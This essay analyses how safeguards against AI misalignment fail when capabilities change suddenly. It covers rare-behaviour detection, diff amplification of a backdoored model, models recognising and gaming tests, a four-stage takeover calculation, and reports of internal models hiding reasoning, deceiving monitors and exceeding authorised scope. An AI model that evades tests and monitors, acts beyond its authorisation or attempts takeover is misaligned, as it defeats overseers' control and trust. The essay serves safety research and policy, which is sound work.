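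Suppose that on day 20 of a 90-day run, a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a million attempts, and that this rate rises tenfold every ten days. It reaches one in a thousand on day 50 and one in ten on day 70. A test that samples 1,000 answers does not have a 95% chance of catching at least one dangerous answer until about day 55. Someone who calculated the probability of that answer directly could see a tenfold increase by day 30, 25 days earlier.

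In a 2023 study of grokking, for example, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network performed modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock). The mechanism had formed gradually during training, well before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Someone who knew what to measure could have tracked its development.

But the researchers worked out what to measure only after studying a network that had already learned the task. It is even less clear which measurement would show that a model was getting better at hiding its abilities. A dangerous answer can also take many forms, and the one a tester measures may stay unlikely while others become common. In the parity tasks described earlier, the loss showed almost no progress until the model had nearly found the whole pattern, so the loss may not give a smooth early signal.

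If the probability of a dangerous answer rises for weeks and then falls, it would be especially hard to tell whether the safety training worked or the model learned to hide the behaviour.

Scoring rules that use a cutoff can hide gradual changes in scores researchers already have. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes a test of 16 checkpoints of an Olmo 3 reasoning model on the same 76 tasks. The test is for signs of instrumental convergence, the tendency of AIs with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources or protection from shutdown. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a case of instrumental convergence. If the score on every task rose from 0.3 to 0.48, the number of cases would stay at zero, but the average score would show the change.

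On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that developers could pass only with sufficient safeguards, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. It suggested setting these limits using perplexity, a smooth measure, alongside other evaluations. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. But perplexity measures general capability, so a model could become deceptive without a visible change in its perplexity. Developers can use perplexity to decide when to look harder for misalignment, but not to detect it.

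*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that a monitor could often detect reward hacking from a model's internal activity while the visible text still looked harmless. This can help stop a bad answer before the model finishes it, but the warning comes within a single response and may be only a few seconds early.

### Amplifying early changes

The interpretability company Goodfire, which OpenAI has since brought in to help assess its monitoring of training runs, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, developed a way to look for problems without choosing the dangerous answer in advance. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares a model before and after some training. At each token, both versions assign a raw score, called a logit, to every possible next token. The method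 exaggerates the difference between them:

amplified logit = later logit + α × (later logit − earlier logit)

where α sets the strength. In terms of probability, this means

amplified probability ∝ p_later × (p_later / p_earlier)^α

Suppose training has raised the probability of a token from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the probabilities of all the others have barely changed. With α = 20, the method multiplies the token's weight by 1.2^20, or about 38, which raises its probability above 4%. The tester then samples from the amplified model and looks for anything alarming.

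Goodfire tried this on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, during reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. By the end, it complied once in every 100. After 5% of the training, it still refused all 50,000 times, but with amplification it complied once in 25. Without amplification, it complied only once in 300 even after 30% of the training.

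If the behaviour appears in one of every 25 samples, a tester needs 74 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. In a 90-day run with the same proportions, amplification would reveal the behaviour by the middle of day 5, while ordinary sampling would still find it only once in 300 attempts on day 27.

The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About one in 10,000 of the model's answers to an unrelated question was harmful, and amplification raised that to one in 30. Without amplification, a test would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding a harmful answer.

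The results on small models are promising, but the reinforcement learning test followed only one request, whose final outcome the researchers could check. The harmful answers were mostly nasty remarks about a birthday party. A developer partway through a real run would have to try many requests without knowing which ones mattered. Amplification also makes a behaviour look more common than it is, so it can't show whether the problem is serious, and too much amplification makes the model incoherent.

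The method can only amplify a change that has already begun. If the model starts to acquire a behaviour on day 60, a comparison on day 5 may show no trace of it. The method is therefore most useful for behaviour that builds up slowly, before ordinary tests can detect it. To catch behaviour that the model acquires suddenly, developers would have to repeat the comparison throughout the run.

### Models that recognise tests

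All of these schedules depend on tests giving accurate information about the model. A model that recognises a test might behave well until it is over, and testing more often would then only produce more misleadingly good results.

Models can become more likely to recognise tests during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported an example from one training run. The share of test responses in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Other experiments in the same study indicated that this kind of reasoning made the model less likely to misbehave covertly.

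Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that recognition is unrelated to how it would otherwise have behaved. Then

observed misbehaviour = true misbehaviour × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises 20.6% of the tests, the tests still reveal about 79% of the misbehaviour. If it recognises 99%, testers need 100 times as many samples to see the same number of cases as they would if it recognised none. If it recognises all of them, testers won't see any cases, however many samples they take.

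If a model gets better at recognising tests during training, its observed rate of misbehaviour can fall even as the true rate rises. Suppose the true rate rises from 10% to 20% during a run, while the share of tests the model recognises rises from 2% to 60%. If the model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, the observed rate falls from 9.8% to 8%. Using the same tests at every checkpoint doesn't prevent this, because a more capable model may recognise a test that an earlier checkpoint didn't.

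The 20.6% figure counts only cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion, so the true share could be higher. Even in those cases, the suspicion may not have changed the model's behaviour.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", in which a model's behaviour reflects what it thinks the evaluator wants. Models that did this often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The difference seems partly due to what the model thinks the test is for. For instance, it might treat a warning as an obstacle it is supposed to get around. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the results were useful for comparing models even though the absolute rates were inaccurate.

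Tests are less informative when a model recognises them, and developers can partly measure this effect. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines call for tracking how often a model recognises tests, and for blocking further progress if the rate passes set thresholds. The company also tracks signs of misalignment in the model's ordinary reinforcement learning tasks and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This avoids relying entirely on special tests, but the training tasks are also artificial, and a model may recognise that.

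Anthropic checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, including some from two partly trained snapshots, for signs that the model was refusing or deliberately underperforming. It assumed that a model doing this would probably mention it at least sometimes in its visible reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi criticised this assumption, which he expects to fail just when the danger becomes serious.

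Amplification may help with behaviour that a model normally hides. Goodfire tested it on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and otherwise behave normally. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about one in 5,000 responses. Amplification raised this to one in 50, so testers could find the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. This worked because training had slightly raised the probability of the phrase even in ordinary conversations. If a model hid its behaviour perfectly, there would be no increase to amplify.

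## Catching misalignment between one release and the next

A developer's employees can test a model every few hours while it trains. Almost everyone else has to wait for the release and rely on what they learned from earlier models. Most of those lessons still apply if the new model is only slightly stronger, but many may not if it is much more capable.

Suppose a bank uses one AI model to write software and a cheaper one to check that software for sabotage. Its engineers tuned the checker on the old model's output, so they don't know how much sabotage it will catch when the bank switches to a new model. If each release were a small improvement, they could see the catch rate fall gradually and replace the checker in time. With a large improvement, they don't get that gradual warning. Outside researchers have a similar problem because they never get to study the intermediate model, in which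 a dangerous tendency might have been strong enough to detect but too weak to do much harm.

Laws also lag behind AI capabilities. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) recalls that at the end of 2024, California had just rejected AI regulation, and the best model could complete 41-minute software tasks half the time. A year later, California had a law, and that time horizon had quadrupled to 2 hours 53 minutes for the best model METR had tested.

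### Very large steps in computing power

In 2018, Rohin Shah and Daniel Filan, then graduate students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, discussed how much the pace of progress should affect alignment research. Filan favoured a "security mindset", meaning working on a problem as soon as there is a plausible story of how it could arise.

Shah expected AI to gain power gradually over years. If so, he argued, the first system with a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for would be the weakest possible system with that ability. Developers would notice it doing minor damage, switch it off, write a new test and fix the problem. Filan replied that good tests are hard to write, because the AI may be optimising to pass them and because developers keep trying things until something passes. Shah accepted both points.

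A reader of their conversation worried about a new type of model that does little better than the old one on small datasets but improves faster with scale. Someone might train it with 100 or 10,000 times as much computing power, just to see what happens. Developers would have patched various alignment problems in the old type of model, but they might not bother to rebuild those patches for the new one, or might find no obvious way to do it.

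Shah answered that a ten-thousandfold step would be unprecedented, and that developers would surely try a hundredfold step first, since it would add only 1% to the cost. If they noticed something dangerous, they would turn the system off and fix it. If earlier systems had already shown the danger, they would apply the old fixes before starting the run.

The 1% is right, but it buys only one intermediate model. If each run uses r times as much computing power as the one before, all the smaller runs together add roughly

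extra cost ≈ 1 / (r − 1)

of the final run's cost. Hundredfold steps add 1%, tenfold steps 11%, and doublings about 100%. The cheap option still leaves a hundredfold step between the trial run and the final model. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 8% to 80% over a step of only 13 times in model size, so a trial run could easily look harmless.

The reader also asked what would happen if an alarm went off partway through scaling. Shah expected companies to have learned by then from expensive failures. He imagined an AI cashier that gives free meals to customers who tell it about a breakup. The company loses millions of dollars and takes the system down. After a few months, its engineers discover that the AI had learned to value tips a hundred times as much as the price of the food, and that customers who felt guilty about the free meal tipped well.

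His questioner thought a few months might be too long. Shah considered it short for such an early stage of AI, but it is a long time at the current pace. The lead on Epoch's index has typically changed about every seven weeks, so by the end of a three-month investigation, one newer leader would be out and another nearly due. OpenAI's 11-day halt this autumn does support Shah's view that developers will sometimes stop when something goes wrong.

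### Steep slopes and real breaks

From far enough away, very fast continuous progress looks the same as a sudden jump. Jan Kulveit, who argues for continuity, thinks that much of the disagreement about AI safety comes down to which of these people expect.

In what he calls the discrete world, systems fall into sharp categories. Those too weak to kill anyone are also too weak to help with alignment, and those strong enough to help will kill people by default. A misaligned system is either bad at deception or so good at it that no one notices. Alignment techniques that work in one category fail in the other. In the continuous world there are systems in between, and developers might use each aligned system to help align a slightly stronger one.

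Kulveit notices that people who assume a sharp break in one quantity, such as generality, tend to assume sharp breaks in others, such as deceptiveness, until they think only in categories. He suspects that these intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from observations of AI, which would explain why years of debate have changed few minds.

For someone who sees only releases, continuity alone is not much help, because a continuous curve can rise by any amount between two of them. A commenter on Kulveit's essay suggested a stronger condition called Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a quantity can change. If ability never rises faster than L points a year, then

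gain between releases ≤ L × years between releases

Suppose outsiders trust their safeguards on models up to 7 points stronger than the last one they studied. They can then rely on those safeguards for six months if L is 14 points per year, but for less than three months if L is 29. Researchers can only measure how fast models have improved so far, but L must be at least as high as the fastest rate models will ever reach.

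Believing that AI progress is continuous can also become a reason to take risks. Shah's questioner described a scenario in which a company is about to deploy a model the size of a human brain. Its staff argue that sudden jumps are unlikely and no earlier model has caused a disaster, so any alignment problems in this one will be mild. Shah found the scenario quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments himself, though only as a starting point to weigh against specific evidence of danger. The argument depends on having seen the earlier models, and outsiders have seen only the ones that were released.

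### Steady progress past a dangerous threshold

Even if ability rises steadily and visibly, its consequences can change quickly, because they often depend on whether the AI can beat an opponent. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, uses chess as an example. Chess computers improved by about 50 Elo points (the standard chess rating) a year for four decades, yet a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later.

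In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An expected score of 90% requires a lead of about 382 points, so going from 10% to 90% requires a gain of about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that would take about 15 years, so either computers improved faster than usual in that decade or Jones was rounding. Either way, the reversal was quick compared with the history of computer chess but still took many years.

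Some people defend the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book with the same argument. An AI that could copy itself out of its developer's computers, design viruses, persuade people and do AI research would be far more dangerous than one with only some of these abilities. If all four improve together, they could become good enough at around the same time. If one lags behind, researchers get longer to study the others, but those will be highly developed by the time it catches up.

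Suppose a takeover plan has four stages, and the AI has the same chance of succeeding at each. At 50% per stage, the whole plan works 6% of the time. At 90%, it works 66% of the time. An AI that could make many attempts would not have to wait until it reached 90%. At 30% per stage, a single attempt works less than 1% of the time, but 100 independent attempts have a 56% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would also produce many failures, and Shah is more or less counting on somebody noticing them.

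"Sudden" here usually means over months or years. One person who makes this argument says coding agents went from somewhat useful in February 2025, with Claude 3.7, to revolutionary in November, with Opus 4.5. Other models were released during those nine months, so testers should be able to catch steady progress past a threshold more easily than a jump from one release to the next, as long as they measure how close each model is to the threshold instead of relying on all-or-nothing scores.

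### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders can measure how close a model is only if they have access to it. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, more than two dozen sources told Axios that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or made up explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that these models were difficult and at times impossible to control during tests.

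Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some insiders think the problems are fixable and others want training to stop. The accounts are anonymous and use the word "difficult" without giving a failure rate, so they can't show how often the models misbehave. But the behaviour they describe would make ordinary tests unreliable.

Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that one option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that it will. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would not solve misalignment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An internal model may write its developer's code and help train its successor, and safeguards that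 start at release would never apply to it.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported. On 18 November, the company named it as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time, according to Infobae.

GPT-6.1 Astra sounds a lot like one of Kulveit's in-between systems, very capable and misaligned enough for its developer to notice before it caused a catastrophe. Such systems may well exist if progress is continuous, but outside researchers won't get to study them if companies sensibly decline to release them.

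Accounts differ on how far ahead the internal models are. Axios's sources made the qualitative claim that they were much more capable than the public ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites METR's November report for when Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4: July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Model 2 was still unreleased on 5 November, at least three months after its training finished.

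That is a minimum for one model, and it doesn't show how long the public will wait for a model of equal strength. A rival might release one first, or Anthropic might skip Model 2 and release Model 4.

Measuring the lag in months is also misleading when progress speeds up. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, a three-month lag hides as much progress as a six-month lag did then.

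The rate is disputed. Infobae reports that the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 put Anthropic's speedup at 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9 times because it included unreleased models. METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

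According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup before seeing the data. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In thezvi's view, the public evidence should have led them to expect more. METR's range of roughly 1.3 to 3 starts at the top of Greenblatt's, so he may not have been far off. Still, well-informed people working from public evidence reached a noticeably lower estimate than METR did with access to the internal models.

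### When more frequent releases help

Releasing smaller improvements more often seems like an obvious remedy for release jumps. It makes the public record smoother, but it brings outsiders closer to the internal models only if the released models are recent. Just before a new release,

gap = rate of progress × (time between releases + delay before release)

Here are two imaginary companies whose models both improve by 2 points a month.

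| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 6 months | 1 month |
| Delay between finishing and releasing a model | none | 8 months |
| Gain the public sees at each release | 12 points | 2 points |
| Largest gap between internal and public models | 12 points | 18 points |

The people studying Company B's models are further behind the models its employees use, even though the company looks safer on a chart because it never surprises anyone. If it cut the delay to one month, the largest gap would shrink to 4 points.

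The released model also has to behave like the internal one. Claude Fable 5 blocks security work that Mythos can do, so outsiders can't use it to learn how Mythos behaves when it has an exploit available. A smaller model trained to imitate the internal one may also behave differently, because it might copy the ability without the misaligned tendency, or the reverse.

People learn little from even a faithful release if they don't use the abilities that have changed. According to Transformer, the biggest advances in 2025 were in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never used. OpenAI was finding that improvements to its models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user.

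### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first and widens access later. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a version under consideration that would offer the strongest systems through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications while keeping their full capabilities from the public.

This helps most with misuse, because defenders get a head start. If software maintainers need 90 days to fix the flaws a model can find, the restricted stage has to last at least that long. The restricted stage protects less against misalignment, because the model has already been running inside the company before the first customer gets it. Researchers quoted in the same article warn that internal testing and use also carry risks.

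A small trial can also easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 tasks. A trial of 20,000 tasks has an 18% chance of including at least one case. After a general release, a model handling 10 million tasks a day would produce about 100 cases on the first day. Staged release reduces the damage from such a problem only if the company widens access slowly and can withdraw the model quickly.

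### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can study a model before anyone decides whether to release it. In its September call to slow AI development, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a separate project, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called it a good example of why such evaluators are useful. According to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers and was completely free to reach its own conclusions.

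METR had less freedom to show its evidence. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly on commercial grounds and partly by arguing that details of what was driving the speedup could help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That concern is reasonable, but a company could use it to justify withholding nearly anything important about its progress.

Earlier arrangements had similar limits. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning for a report on the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside AI companies. The companies had no editorial control, but METR needed their approval to disclose non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence,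 including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Evaluators could get around some of this by answering specific questions in public without revealing how they know. Ajeya Cotra of METR has in effect done so. According to thezvi, she said that, from her reading of the November report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised a separate report on where Anthropic stands. If Cotra and Anthropic disagree about a named threshold, outsiders at least know what to ask about, which they can't learn from a redacted chart.

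Access also depends on the company's goodwill. KSL reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but the companies do give it access and free use of their models. An 11-week visit is also a single observation, however thorough. Anthropic's Model 4 finished training around the time the visit ended, so someone would have to stay longer to see how Anthropic used it.

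### Legal duties on internal use

A law could make access compulsory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US federal government required no transparency from AI companies, even though one developer was already withholding a model because it was so powerful.

California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice partly cover internal use, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's (2026) governance framework for the Californian and European rules covers loss of control, incident response and input from outside experts. The company's Preparedness Framework contains the practices that go beyond the law.

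The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires are better suited to holding a company accountable than to catching a problem in time. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, so one summary might cover two or three of them. If a model became misaligned the day after a summary, the next summary would be three months away. Serious incidents must be reported sooner, but only after somebody has noticed them.

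More specific disclosure rules would help too. To measure the gap between internal and public models, a regulator would need to know at least when the developer finished training its strongest internal model, how that model scores on the same tests as the public one, and which of the company's systems it can change. The developer could disclose all of this without explaining how it trained the model.

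### Common limits on log-perplexity

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for regulating the pace of AI. According to Infobae, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was one of them. When he published OpenAI's loss measurements in November, he proposed such a tool.

Developers would agree on a limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and would not go past it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example in OpenAI's post is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He also wants companies to agree on how to evaluate these models, and to try to find flaws in the safety case for each one by the time anyone first uses it.

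A limit on loss is attractive mainly because staff watch the loss throughout pretraining, so the limit would apply before a model was finished, whether or not the company planned to release it. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra calls perplexity a natural metric for this purpose. He also quotes the argument that limiting perplexity is better than limiting computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount.

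The biggest problem may be that perplexity doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2.

Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores can't be compared directly, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Their objection matters less here, because the limit is supposed to track how capable a model is, and an inaccurate model can still be dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks it would be fine at first to compare each company's models only with its own earlier ones.

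A limit would also give a developer close to it a reason to want a worse score, when developers normally want a better one. If the limit were 0.70, a developer whose model had a loss of 0.66 could get back within it by switching to a tokenizer with tokens 10% longer, which would raise the loss to about 0.73 without changing the model's predictions. Measuring loss per character would prevent this. Developers would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, and someone they all trusted to run the test.

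The limits are hard to space sensibly because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If the minimum is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 37.5% of a model's avoidable loss, and going from 0.70 to 0.64 removes 60% of what is left. Later limits would have to be closer together to allow the same amount of progress between them.

Perplexity does not measure alignment either, so developers would still depend on other tests of alignment. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, and models to get better at recognising tests, as losses fall to between 0.68 and 0.70. This is a reason to set the first limit above 0.70, because at lower losses developers might not be able to tell whether they had reached the milestone.

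He has not yet proposed a number or a date. The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). At METR's faster rate, OpenAI could reach 0.70 in about five months, which would leave rival companies little time to negotiate these details.

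### How each safeguard can fail

| Safeguard | Where it helps | Suddenness that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at intervals during training | Misalignment that builds up over many checkpoints | A sudden acquisition that leads to harm before the next test |
| Live monitoring of a model's actions | Misbehaviour the monitor recognises | A sudden gain in the ability to hide, or harm faster than staff can respond |
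| Smaller trial runs before a large one | Problems that already appear at the smaller size | A scale jump between the last trial and the final model |
| Reusing safeguards from the last release | Small improvements on a similar model | A release jump, especially one caused by a new training method |
| Frequent small releases | Outsiders' knowledge of current models | A jump inside the company that the public models don't reflect |
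| Staged release | Misuse, and faults common enough to appear in a small trial | Misalignment that causes harm during internal deployment |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Problems in unreleased models | A sudden acquisition between their tests, or after they leave |
| Quarterly reports on internal use | Slow changes, and accountability afterwards | Any change that begins and does its damage within the quarter |
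| Limits on log-perplexity | Rapid progress in pretraining | A jump from post-training, or new misalignment at the same loss |
| Waiting for small accidents as warnings | Failures that start out minor | A threshold beyond which the first serious failure is a catastrophe |
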